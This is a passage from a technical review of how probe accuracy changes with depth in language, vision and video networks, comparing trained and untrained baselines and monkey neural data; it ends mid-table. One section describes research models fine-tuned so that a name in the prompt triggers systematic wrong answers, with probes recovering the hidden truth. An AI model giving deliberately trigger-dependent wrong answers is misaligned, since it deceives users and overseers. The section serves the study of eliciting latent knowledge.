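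### Forty-two peaks before the output

The pattern is widespread in language models, including some that barely use attention. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, probed 21 pretrained models. Six were transformers, nine were state-space models or close relatives, and six were hybrids. The state-space models and their relatives carry information along a text in a fixed-size memory instead of giving each token direct access to all the earlier ones.

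Each model did two retrieval tasks. In the key-value task, the prompt lists 35 pairs of random identifiers, and the model has to give the partner of one of them. In the document task, the prompt contains 13 documents, one of which answers a question. Hoang and colleagues trained linear probes on the prompt's last token to predict the answer's position in the prompt. There were 11 possible positions in the first task and seven in the second, so chance accuracy was 9.1% and 14.3%.

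Accuracy peaked before the final layer in all 42 combinations of model and task, and between one third and two thirds of the way through the network in 35 of them. The averages below exclude the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Models | Key-value task, peak | Key-value task, final layer | Document task, peak | Document task, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 94.2% | 78.3% | 68.2% | 40.9% |
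| State-space | 65.0% | 49.5% | 43.1% | 28.9% |
| Hybrids | 99.0% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 40.4% |

The count of 42 makes the pattern look more uniform than it is. With 24 to 64 layers to choose from, the best is unlikely to be the last even if the curve is nearly flat. On the key-value task, probe accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 100.0% at the best layer to 99.8% at the last. But it fell from 89.7% to 62.1% for GPT-Neo-1.3B on the same task, and from 75.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on the document task. Choosing the best layer can't produce differences of that size. When Hoang and colleagues shuffled the labels, even the best layer scored less than one percentage point above chance.

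Their data also allow a rough comparison with the second view, on which late layers compress. They measured how widely the token vectors of a text spread out, using the effective rank

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of token vectors divided by the sum of all of them. If the vectors spread equally in r directions, the effective rank is r. At the output, transformers kept 87% of their peak effective rank on average and state-space models kept 55%, yet probe accuracy on the key-value task fell by almost the same amount in both, 15.8 and 15.5 points.

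Mamba2 and a hybrid version with some attention layers, matched in size and training data, both kept only 10% to 12% of their peak effective rank on that task. The probe's final accuracy was 55.1% for Mamba2 and 90.8% for the hybrid. Loss of rank therefore does not reliably predict how much a probe can still decode, at least across models. The comparison is indirect, because effective rank describes the tokens within one text, while the probe must distinguish between prompts.

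### Needed for the task but not for the next word

These results rule out the simplest explanation by irrelevance, in which only quantities that the task never needs will fade, because a model has to locate the answer to retrieve it. But the probe reads the answer's position in the prompt, which no longer matters once attention has copied the answer itself to the last token. In the same way, the frequency of a wave no longer matters once the network has the next sample. The first view can therefore explain the fall as well as the fourth can.

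*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) comes closer to a real test of this view because it probes for the answer itself. Its probes use the first few tokens of a language model's written reasoning to predict the model's final answer. They did best at layers between the middle and the end, not at the last layer.

The task requires the final answer, but at each reasoning token the last layer has to predict the next word, which might be "First" whatever the answer turns out to be. In an image classifier, the label is the output, and Alain and Bengio's probes predicted it most accurately at the last layer. Irrelevance can explain a late fall in a language model's probe accuracy only if it means irrelevance to the next token.

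Other recent results are mixed. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of how language models process correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, reports the usual rise and fall in all six models that could be measured. Probe accuracy started at chance, peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the network, and then fell by 0.07 to 0.12 by the final layer.

But *How Much is Left?* (2026) found no late rise in error when it used a probe to estimate how many more tokens Qwen3-4B would write. The probe's error fell through the middle layers and levelled off at about 80 tokens in the upper third.

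*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) describes another exception, in four diffusion language models, which generate text by refining all of it over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. Probe accuracy for sentiment generally rose with depth and levelled off in the upper layers, at over 97% in the two larger models. Sentiment may help to predict words almost anywhere in a text. If so, it stays relevant to the output, and the fourth view wouldn't predict a fall.

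### The last layer as a source of features

Engineers often use a language model's last layer as a general summary of a text. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested this practice on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. In both transformers and state-space models, some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task. The average advantage of the best layer ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points. They argue that this happens because the last layer can become "overly specialized to the pretraining objective".

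Skean and colleagues also measured the spread of the token vectors at each layer, using an entropy closely related to effective rank. In models that predict the next token, the spread dipped markedly in the middle of the network, and image models trained in a similar way showed the same dip. The layers that work best as features are therefore often near the point of greatest compression, after which the vectors spread out again. This fits poorly with the idea that late layers lose information by compressing, but it is what we'd expect if they add new content for the prediction.

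Probe accuracy also depends on the position within a layer that the probe reads. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* compares eight positions in each layer, using more than 144,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and nine language models. In the language models, reading the residual stream 60% of the way through the model instead of at the end raised average accuracy by only about half a point. Reading the input to the MLP at the same depth raised it by 2.4 points, which was 86% of the gain from the best combination of layer and position.

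The input to the MLP is the stream just before the MLP adds its output, with each token's vector rescaled to a standard size. Probes on this input may work better because it excludes the MLP's output, which would fit the deletion results for the robot model. Or the rescaling may help, since these probes use an average over all the tokens of a text, and without rescaling a few very long vectors can dominate the average.

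In the vision models, probes usually worked best on the hidden units inside an MLP. Reading these units in the last layer recovered 42% of the available improvement, compared with 32% for choosing the best layer of the stream. Probing only the stream can therefore make a vision model's last layer look worse than it is. But the hidden units generally outnumber the coordinates of the stream, so part of their advantage may come from the random-feature effect that Kutluozen and colleagues described.

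The same paper also reports probe accuracy before and after a change in the training target. Before fine-tuning, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer when the probed images differed a lot from the pretraining images. Fine-tuning the model to output the probed labels for those images made accuracy rise steadily to the last layers. The fall therefore isn't a fixed property of late layers.

### Two studies of V-JEPA 2

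The fourth view can also apply to networks that have no vocabulary or classes. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting its own representations of hidden parts of a video. Joseph and colleagues found that physical quantities are most readable in the middle of this network. They suspect that its last layers serve the prediction task and don't necessarily preserve information about individual objects, and they offer this as a hypothesis for later work.

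*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* seems to contradict the finding that probe accuracy falls in late layers. It tests V-JEPA 2 with three kinds of probe on two benchmarks, and the final layer gave the best result in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, the best result came three quarters of the way through the network.

| | Joseph and colleagues | *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* |
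|---|---|---|
| Depths probed | Every layer | 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% |
| Test of physical possibility | IntPhys | IntPhys2 and Minimal Video Pairs |
| What counts as correct | A single clip | A whole scene of four clips, or both clips in a pair |
| Probes | Linear, and one with attention | Linear, a small neural network, and one with attention |
| Best depth in V-JEPA 2 | Middle third | Usually the final layer |

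Several of these differences can't account for the disagreement. Probing only four depths could miss the exact peak, but if readability declined steadily after the middle, it should still be higher at 75% depth than in the last layer. Both studies applied linear probes to an average over the video's patches, and both tuned the ridge penalty on large weights, so a fixed penalty can't explain the disagreement either.

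The remaining differences are in the benchmarks and the scoring. In IntPhys, the possible and impossible versions of a clip differ only at a single break point, for example when an object vanishes. IntPhys2 has more complex scenes, and a scene counts as correct only if the probe rates both possible clips above both impossible ones. Its test set has 51 scenes, so each scene is worth about two percentage points. The attention probe scored 66.0% at V-JEPA 2's final layer, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs, so which layer scores best on this benchmark could well be due to chance.

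The results for Minimal Video Pairs are harder to dismiss. Each of the 989 pairs in the test set contains two similar-looking videos with opposite answers. The small neural network probe got 52% of the pairs right a quarter of the way through V-JEPA 2 and 86% at the final layer. Shuffling the frames lowered the final-layer score by 46 points, so the probe wasn't relying only on static cues.

The two studies agree more closely on VideoMAE-v2, where four of the six combinations peaked halfway through the network and only one at the end. The safest conclusion is that V-JEPA 2's late layers make some physical information harder to read and leave other information readable. Testing both sets of benchmarks on every layer of the same version of the model would show which information becomes harder to read.

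Evidence from Joseph and colleagues also suggests that the late layers spread the direction of motion over more of the representation, which is closer to the third view. They trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the representation it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. They could remove roughly 40 to 50 independent features around the depth where direction first becomes readable, and up to 80 near the output. If the late layers had hidden direction under other content or cancelled it, fewer successive probes should have worked.

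### Reading from the earliest informative layer

Many researchers who use probes as tools avoid the last layers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made this a rule in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wanted probes that recover the correct answer from a language model's activations even when its output is wrong. To test such probes, they fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

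Linear probes trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's usually still gave the correct answer in the middle layers, even though the model gave the wrong one. In later layers, it became less predictable whether a probe would match the correct answer or the model's output.

The truth could still be decoded from the last layer. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's own prompts with the correct labels, the final layer gave an AUROC (also called AUC) of about 0.86 on hard questions, nearly the same as for Alice's. But transfer from one kind of prompt to the other failed. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the coming output are the same, so a late-layer probe trained on them can score well by relying on the output, and it will then be wrong on Bob's. An ordinary accuracy curve wouldn't show this effect of specialisation, because it tests the probe on the same kind of input it was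 trained on.

Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the earliest layer that satisfies

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

where both values come from held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. If the best layer reaches 0.90, any layer with at least 0.88 qualifies, and they take the first. If no layer qualifies, they use the middle one. Applying the rule doesn't require correct answers for the prompts on which the model is unreliable, which in practice nobody may have.

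The paper's best method was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. With this rule, it closed 75% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth. The rule selects a layer before the model's output dominates the representation, and the probe loses at most 5% of its advantage over chance on prompts like those it was trained on.

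## Does training cause the fall, or does depth alone?

Layers with random weights lose information about their input, so probe accuracy may fall with depth even in an untrained network. All four views attribute the late-layer fall to training, but a fall in a trained network is weak evidence for any of them until we know how accuracy would change across the same layers without training.

### What random layers do to a quantity

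In a layer with n inputs, m ReLU units and random Gaussian weights, about half the units are on for a typical input. The others output zero, and a small change to the input doesn't alter that. If m equals n, only about n/2 units respond to small changes, so the input can move slightly in about n/2 independent directions without changing the output.

A little over twice as many units as input dimensions would be enough for a typical input, which turns on about half the units, but some inputs turn on far fewer. Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, studied how wide a random layer must be to keep every pair of inputs distinct. As the input dimension grows, the probability of this tends to zero if the ratio of units to input dimensions is below a threshold, and to one if it is above. Xie proved that the threshold lies between 4 and 7, and numerical estimates put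 it near 6.7. Most layers in real networks are much narrower than that. Carefully chosen weights need a ratio of only 2, so a trained layer could in principle lose less information than a random one.

Even very wide random layers make inputs harder to tell apart. Let c be the cosine of the angle between two inputs. After one wide random ReLU layer, the cosine becomes

c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π

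In an untrained ReLU network, two inputs at right angles start with a cosine similarity of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) reports that after enough layers all inputs become perfectly correlated, even if the random weights have the scale that best preserves the signal. As inputs approach that point, a latent quantity is encoded only in small differences between nearly identical representations. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) shows that the number of layers this takes depends on the variance of the random weights and biases. How steeply probe accuracy falls in an untrained network therefore depends on both the architecture and how the researcher draws the weights.

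However, random layers can also help a probe, because they supply the random features that Kutluozen and colleagues described. Alain and Bengio probed a small untrained network for the identity of handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. Random layers did much worse in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), which fixed the first few layers of a larger image classifier at random values and trained the rest. Accuracy was close to chance with three or more random layers, though this may be partly because training failed, since the loss never converged with three random layers.

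The shape of the untrained curve also depends on the type of network. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) probed speech models for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. In untrained recurrent networks, which process a recording one moment at a time, phonemes became substantially easier to read with depth, while in an untrained transformer the curve was flat. Averaging the recurrent networks' activations over a whole utterance removed most of the phoneme information from the untrained versions, because their random activations averaged out to nearly zero. Different probes can therefore give different baselines for the same untrained network.

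### Comparing levels and comparing slopes

An untrained baseline is the score of the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. Write T(ℓ) for the trained network's score at layer ℓ and U(ℓ) for the untrained one's. A level comparison takes the difference at a single layer, T(ℓ) − U(ℓ), and shows whether training made the quantity easier or harder to read there. A slope comparison asks whether the trained curve falls more than the untrained one. If p is the layer where the trained curve peaks and L is the last layer, the excess fall is

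[T(p) − T(L)] − [U(p) − U(L)]

Rearranging the terms gives [T(p) − U(p)] − [T(L) − U(L)], so the excess fall also equals how much the trained network's advantage shrinks between the peak and the last layer.

The two comparisons can give different impressions of the same network. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a 12-layer transformer trained to classify images. One linear probe predicted whether each small patch of a photograph contains the edge of an object. Its average precision, which would be about 0.34 for guessing, was 0.833 at layer 5 and 0.617 at layer 12. An untrained copy scored 0.601 and 0.593 at the same layers. The trained network's score fell by 0.208 more than the untrained copy's, so nearly all of the fall depends on training. Sanghavi writes that the final block discards geometric information, but the trained network still scored 0.024 higher than the untrained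 copy at the last layer.

Sanghavi also probed for depth, the distance to each patch, and the effect of training depended on the probe. With a linear probe, the average error at the last layer was lower for the trained network (0.99 metres) than for the untrained one (1.09 metres). With a small neural network as the probe, it was higher for the trained network (1.26 metres) than for the untrained one (1.17 metres). Sanghavi attributes the trained network's poor result to overfitting by the larger probe.

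Probe accuracy falls in the Othello experiments, but training may not be the cause. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one eight-layer transformer on championship games and another on random legal games, then probed each layer for whether every square was black, white or empty. The table gives the probes' error rates, with the untrained network measured at the layer where probes did best on the trained one.

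| Training games and probe | Trained, best layer | Trained, last layer | Untrained, same layer | Untrained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, linear | 23.6% | 24.3% | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| Random legal, linear | 20.4% | 23.1% | 27.6% | 28.9% |
| Championship, nonlinear | 9.4% | 12.4% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Random legal, nonlinear | 1.7% | 4.6% | 26.2% | 26.4% |

Between the best layer and the last, the linear probe's error rose by 0.7 points in the championship network, but by 0.9 points over the same layers in the untrained network. In the network trained on random legal games, the error rose by 2.7 points, about twice the rise in the untrained network. With nonlinear probes, accuracy fell by about three points in both trained networks and by less than one point in the untrained network, so that fall does depend on training. Probes were still more accurate on all the trained networks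 than on the untrained one at every layer.

In a language model, random layers can degrade information that the trained word embeddings already contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the coordinates of places on a small model, Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. With the same embeddings but all later layers randomised, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, so depth alone lowered it by about 0.07. The trained model's final layers scored clearly higher than the randomised ones.

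The same paper probes the language model BERT for parts of speech. Probes on every layer were more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but only those on the middle layers were more accurate than probes on networks with random weights. Much of the information about parts of speech is in the embeddings and is still there after random layers, so the early and late scores don't show that training put it there.

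### Shape, texture and colour

To study the effect of training, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images whose features they could control. Each image showed a shape at a random position and angle, with its shape, texture and colour each varying independently among ten options. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to report one of these three features, the target, and then trained linear probes to read all three from the upper layers. They chose each probe's learning rate and weight penalty from 36 combinations, so a badly chosen penalty is unlikely to explain their results.

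In untrained networks, probes could already read all three features well above chance. Colour was the easiest, then shape, then texture. In AlexNet, a probe on the last convolutional layer read colour perfectly, but accuracy for every feature declined through the fully connected layers after it. A second set of images, in which small letters formed the outline of a large one, gave the same pattern. Accuracy for both letters was above 60% at the last convolutional layer (chance was 4.3%) and then dropped.

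Narrow layers may account for much of this decline in untrained networks. AlexNet's last convolutional layer outputs 9,216 numbers, but Hermann and Lampinen reduced each fully connected layer from the usual 4,096 units to 29 for the coloured shapes and 95 for the letters, in proportion to the number of classes. A probe on 29 random units has far fewer features to combine than a probe on thousands. Hermann and Lampinen leave the effect of width to future work.

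Training raised probe accuracy for the target feature, except where accuracy was already perfect in the untrained network. It lowered accuracy for the other features, though they stayed above chance. Both before and after training, accuracy for these other features was highest at the last convolutional layer and lower after it. Training therefore explains part of their low accuracy near the output, but accuracy would have fallen even without it.

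Probe accuracy for the irrelevant features may stay above chance partly because the random starting weights already carry them. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations in the reuse of pre-trained models* (2025) tests this idea by changing the starting weights. A network trained from random weights used parts of the image that were irrelevant to its task. When the starting weights for those parts were set to zero, the trained network did not use most of them.

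Training can also suppress a feature that predicts the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which shape and colour always went together, so either was enough to predict the label. After training, colour was almost perfectly readable, but shape was harder to read from AlexNet's last convolutional layer than it had been before. When shape and texture went together, texture became harder to read. In both cases, training suppressed the feature that had been harder to read before training.

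In a further experiment, neither feature always agreed with the label. A small network took 32 binary digits as input. Half of them held an easy feature, which a linear probe could read directly, and the other half held a hard feature, which depended on whether two digits matched. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature agreed only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more. Probes then did poorly on the hard feature, and nonlinear probes did little better.

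Probes for the hard feature scored at chance before training, so their low score afterwards means that the network never made the feature readable. Shape, by contrast, was readable before training and became less so. Without the untrained baseline, the network would seem to have suppressed both features.

### How much of its input each layer passes on

Probes for chosen features don't show what a layer does to the rest of its input. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output, using the convolutional layers of nine networks trained on ImageNet.

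A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many small patches of its input. A patch K positions wide and K high, with C_in numbers at each position, contains d = C_in · K² numbers, which the layer turns into C_out numbers. Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 48,000 images, passed the patches through the layer, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's output. They call the R² on held-out patches the layer's recoverability.

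Recoverability generally fell with depth. In seven of the nine networks, the scores for layers whose patches span more than one position started close to 1 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4. In MobileNetV2 the score fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose at the last layer.

Depth itself doesn't seem to be the main cause. Spiridonov and colleagues define effective compression as

k₉₈ / C_out

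where k₉₈ is the number of principal components, or independent directions of variation, needed to account for 98% of the variance in the patches. The ratio compares how many directions the input uses with how many numbers the layer has to describe them. If a patch varied equally in k directions and a linear layer had C outputs, the best possible R² would be C/k, or 1 if C was at least k. Real layers can do better than this when a few directions hold most of the variance.

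The simpler ratio d/C_out can mislead because patches rarely use all d directions. For example, four layers in ResNet-50 each turn 1,152 numbers into 128, so d/C_out is 9 for all of them.

| Layer in the group | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Recoverability jumps at the second layer because the patches there vary in about half as many directions. Across networks, the rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91, excluding AlexNet, which has too few layers. Depth predicts recoverability well only where it correlates with compression. Its rank correlation with recoverability was −0.97 in VGG-16 but only −0.28 in ResNet-50 and −0.18 in MobileNetV2. VGG-16 repeats one kind of layer, so compression tends to increase with depth. The other two alternate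 between layers that narrow the representation and layers that widen it, and the widening layers pass on almost everything, however deep they are.

### Copying one trained property at a time

To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced one layer's weights with random ones, gave the layer the same patches, and fitted a new decoder. They tested the nine networks and four more trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Recoverability was lower on average with the trained weights in 10 of the 13 networks, but most differences were small. The differences ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and Spiridonov and colleagues consider differences smaller than about 0.01 too small to trust.

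A small average can hide larger effects that cancel out. In SqueezeNet, the average difference was −0.006, but training raised recoverability by 0.167 in the layers that narrow the representation and lowered it by 0.130 in those that span several positions. To see which features of the trained weights matter, Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property at a time onto random weights:

| Property copied | What it controls | Effect on recoverability |
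|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Which directions the layer reads and writes | Higher in 11 of 13 networks |
| Singular values | How strongly it amplifies each direction | Lower in 13 of 13 |
| Activation sparsity | How often each unit is on | Lower in 13 of 13 |
| Normalisation settings | The scale and offset of each unit | Lower in 9 of 10 |

In ResNet-50, the net effect of training was only −0.003, probably because trained layers read the directions in which their input varies most, which helps reconstruction, but also amplify some directions far more than others and keep more units off, which hurts it. Copying the singular vectors added 0.035, while copying the singular values and the sparsity subtracted 0.021 and 0.022, respectively. No single property explained the difference between trained and random weights in all the networks.

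These random layers receive their input from trained layers, so they are not a full untrained baseline. In VGG-16's last layer, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 versions was almost the same with trained weights (0.124) as with random ones (0.123), so it comes from the layers' input. Earlier layers trained to separate ten classes probably leave fewer directions of variation than those trained to separate a hundred, as in the tunnel effect, and a narrow layer can pass on almost all of what remains. A late layer can therefore have high recoverability even when little of the original image has survived.

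Recoverability is also a poor measure of whether a layer preserves any particular latent quantity. It gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and a chair's orientation may account for very little of that variance. A layer's output could be enough to reconstruct 95% of its input's variance even if the orientation were lost completely. In ResNet-50, each block's input also bypasses the block's convolutional layers and is added to their output, so the network can keep information that one of those layers drops.

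### What a baseline can assign to training

If a quantity is harder to read from a layer after training than before, as contrast was in VGG-16's late layers, training lowered its readability there. The comparison must allow for chance differences between random networks. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests networks for brain recordings, found that the scores of two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. Sanghavi used only one untrained network, so the 0.024 advantage for edges at the last layer could easily be noise.

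*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends testing many random networks. If B of them give scores, the p-value is

(1 + number that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Replacing each score with the drop from layer p to the last layer would test the fall itself.

Training may have changed a network substantially even when its probe scores are close to the untrained baseline. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a molecule-designing network for chemical properties such as size and weight, and the scores for an untrained copy were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. The probes could read these properties from random combinations of the input, so their scores would reflect little of what the network had learned.

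A steeper fall in accuracy in a trained network is also ambiguous. Training made edges much easier to read in the middle of Sanghavi's transformer, so accuracy had further to fall in the late layers than it did in the untrained copy. Random late layers might have degraded the same signal just as much. Researchers can test this by keeping the trained early layers and randomising only the later ones, as Muratore and colleagues did in their hybrid versions of VGG-16.

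Another option is to compare two trained networks with the same architecture, as Hackett and colleagues did with a model before and after robot training. Because both networks have the same number of layers, depth can't explain a difference between them.

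## Must a task-irrelevant quantity fade with depth?

A quantity doesn't have to fade with depth just because the output doesn't depend on it. An object's position, size and pose don't determine its category, yet they become easier to read at later stages in several networks trained to categorise objects, and in the visual cortex of monkeys. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with coloured shapes, however, training made features harder to read if the task didn't need them.

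### Position, size and pose in monkeys and in a network

Primates recognise objects with a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in later areas respond to larger parts of the visual field, and an object's category is easier to read from their activity. On the traditional account, later neurons pool signals over many positions and sizes, so position and size should be hard to read from IT. Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo tested this prediction in a 2016 study. Yamins (2017) presents the results in *Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation*.

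Hong and colleagues recorded from about 300 sites in V4 and IT while macaques looked at 5,760 images of 64 objects in eight categories. The objects varied in position, size and pose, and each appeared on a randomly chosen photograph, so the background did not predict the category. They counted the spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared and averaged the counts over 25 to 50 showings of each image. They then fitted linear classifiers and regressions to these counts, to the raw pixels, and to the output of a computer model of V1.

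IT gave better predictions than V4 or the V1 model for category and all 14 other properties, including horizontal and vertical position, size, and rotation about three axes. V4 did better than the V1 model on most of them. V1 was only a model, so the recordings cover a single step, from V4 to IT. IT also isn't the last stage of processing in the brain. Unlike a classifier, an animal needs to know where objects are as well as what they are, so it has a reason to keep information about position.

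The study's artificial network avoids this problem because it was trained only to categorise. Hong and colleagues used ImageNet photographs for the training, leaving out the categories in their test images, and then read the same properties from the network's layers. Position became easier to read as training went on, "even though the goal was to become INVARIANT to position", in Yamins's words. Position, size and rotation also became easier to read at each of the network's six layers, and the top hidden layer gave the best result for every property. The network therefore showed no late-layer fall for properties that a classifier supposedly discards.

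### Using location to remove clutter

In *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021) studied why a classifier might extract such properties. They trained five small recurrent networks to recognise 20 categories of handwritten digits and clothing. Each image contained one intact object among pieces of seven scrambled ones. The object's horizontal location, vertical location, orientation and scale each had two possible values, so chance accuracy for a probe of any of them was 50%.

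The networks have two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and they process each image in four time steps. From the second step on, each layer also receives signals from itself and from later layers at the previous step. These signals scale its activations:

activation = feedforward activation × (1 + recurrent signal)

The recurrent signals also reach the input image, so the network can dim parts of the picture before looking at it again.

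The networks categorised 81.2% of test images correctly, compared with 5% for guessing. Linear probes for location, orientation and scale averaged 65.2%, 73.0%, 82.5% and 84.9% at the four successive time steps. These figures show change over time rather than depth. A later step is somewhat like a deeper stage because it builds on the results of the step before, but each figure is an average over layers, so probe accuracy could still fall from one layer to the next within a step.

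Part of the rise may be a by-product of removing the clutter. Suppose an image contains eight equally bright spots at independent random positions, and a linear probe has to report the position of one of them. If the probe can't tell the spots apart, the best it can do is to use their average position, which gives an R² of 1/8. If the network dims the other seven to a fraction g of the target's brightness, the best R² becomes

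R² = 1 / (1 + 7g²)

With g = 0.2, that equals 0.78. A network that isolates an object to recognise it can therefore make the object's position easier to read, even if training doesn't require the position.

Thorat and colleagues also tested whether the networks rely on this information. They replaced the recurrent signal with one from an altered image, for example one with the object in a different place. Since any disturbance might do some harm, they compared the result with a disturbance of the same size in a random direction:

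importance = (accuracy with random change − accuracy with wrong value) / original accuracy

At the third and fourth steps, when the networks removed most of the clutter, sending a wrong location back to the input image did more harm than the random change. Wrong values for location, orientation and scale also did extra harm in the convolutional layers. The recurrent signal in the fully connected layer carried the same information, but wrong values there did no extra harm, and removing the recurrent connection didn't lower accuracy.

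### Why a classifier may need the variables that distort its input

Thorat and colleagues connect their results to earlier proposals that separating categories well may require a network to represent the variables that change an object's appearance. A simple case involves size and distance. An object of width T at distance d takes up an angle of roughly

s = T / d

A car 1.8 metres wide at 18 metres and a toy car 9 centimetres wide at 90 centimetres both give s = 0.1. To tell them apart by size, a network has to compute T = s·d, so it must use the distance d even though its task is only to output the category.

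The argument doesn't show that every classifier must represent every distorting variable. A network could recognise a shape anywhere in the picture by applying the same detector at every position and keeping the strongest response, as in the traditional account of IT. This works without an estimate of position if the picture contains little else. In a cluttered picture, pooling over positions mixes the object's features with those of its surroundings, and an estimate of the object's position helps separate them.

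The argument also gives more reason to expect the network to extract d than to retain it. Once the network has computed T, it no longer needs d. Probe accuracy for a distorting variable could therefore rise through the middle layers and still fall before the output.

Keeping the variable may do no harm. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* reports that neurons in V4 encode an object's position in directions at right angles to those for several other features. A linear readout along one of those other directions ignores changes in position. Jaffe and colleagues found a similar separation between the flankers and the central bird.

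### Training monkeys to recognise objects

If categorisation draws on position and size, learning new objects should make these properties easier to decode. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, tested this with three macaques that had learned to recognise eight objects and three that had not. In training, the objects appeared at random positions, sizes and rotations on unrelated backgrounds, and only the object's identity determined the reward. The researchers then recorded neural activity in IT while both groups passively viewed 640 new images of the same objects.

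Linear decoders predicted the object's identity 23% better from the trained monkeys' activity than from the untrained monkeys'. They also did better on properties that had never earned a reward:

| Property | Improvement in decoding |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 21% |
| Vertical position | 21% |
| Distance from the centre of gaze | 34% |
| Size | 50% |
| Rotation about any of three axes | Not significant |

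Rotation and size were equally irrelevant to the reward, so irrelevance alone doesn't determine how training affects a property. The study compares different animals, three in each group, rather than the same animals before and after training, so individual differences could explain some of the gap.

Sörensen and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained image networks on the monkeys' task. Of 660 resulting networks, 208 recognised the objects about as well as the trained monkeys did, and 59 of these also matched the changes in how IT encoded object identity. These 59 best predicted the gains in position and size, although the researchers hadn't selected them for that. However, the layers they compared with IT were typically in the last third of each network and never at the very end, so a gain there is compatible with a fall in later layers.

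### Position in the image frame

Deeper convolutional layers of an ordinary classifier also carry more information about position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and trained a single convolutional layer to predict each point's distance from the left edge of the image. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.10, 0.34, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.66 from the first block of the network to the fifth.

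Deeper blocks generally have more channels (512 in the last, 64 in the first), which gives the readout more features to use. But the correlation also rose between the fourth and fifth blocks, which both have 512 channels.

Much of the position information comes from zero-padding, the border of zeros that convolutional layers add around their input to preserve its size. Units near the edge respond to the border, and later layers spread this signal inwards. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16, the correlation for all five blocks together dropped from 0.74 to 0.38. In versions of VGG trained to label every pixel or to find the most noticeable object, the correlation was above 0.96. Training on a task that needs position therefore makes it much easier to decode, although plenty of position information remains without such training.

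This quantity is a point's place in the frame, whatever the picture shows there, and it differs from the one Hong and colleagues measured. The readout has to infer it from activations in a small neighbourhood. A probe with access to the whole layer would have nothing to infer, because its input would already specify where each activation came from. Islam and colleagues also removed VGG-16's final pooling and classification layers, so their curve ends before the layers where a fall would be most likely.

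### Reconciling the rises with the falls

The experiments differ in several ways that might explain why some found a rise and others a fall.

| Experiment | Result | Readout | Last hidden layer included | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muratore and colleagues, VGG-16 | Contrast and orientation fall | Single units | Yes | 1,000 |
| Hermann and Lampinen, AlexNet | Irrelevant shape, texture or colour falls | Linear probe | Yes | 10 |
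| Hong and colleagues, network | Position, size and rotation rise | Linear probe | Yes | Many (ImageNet) |
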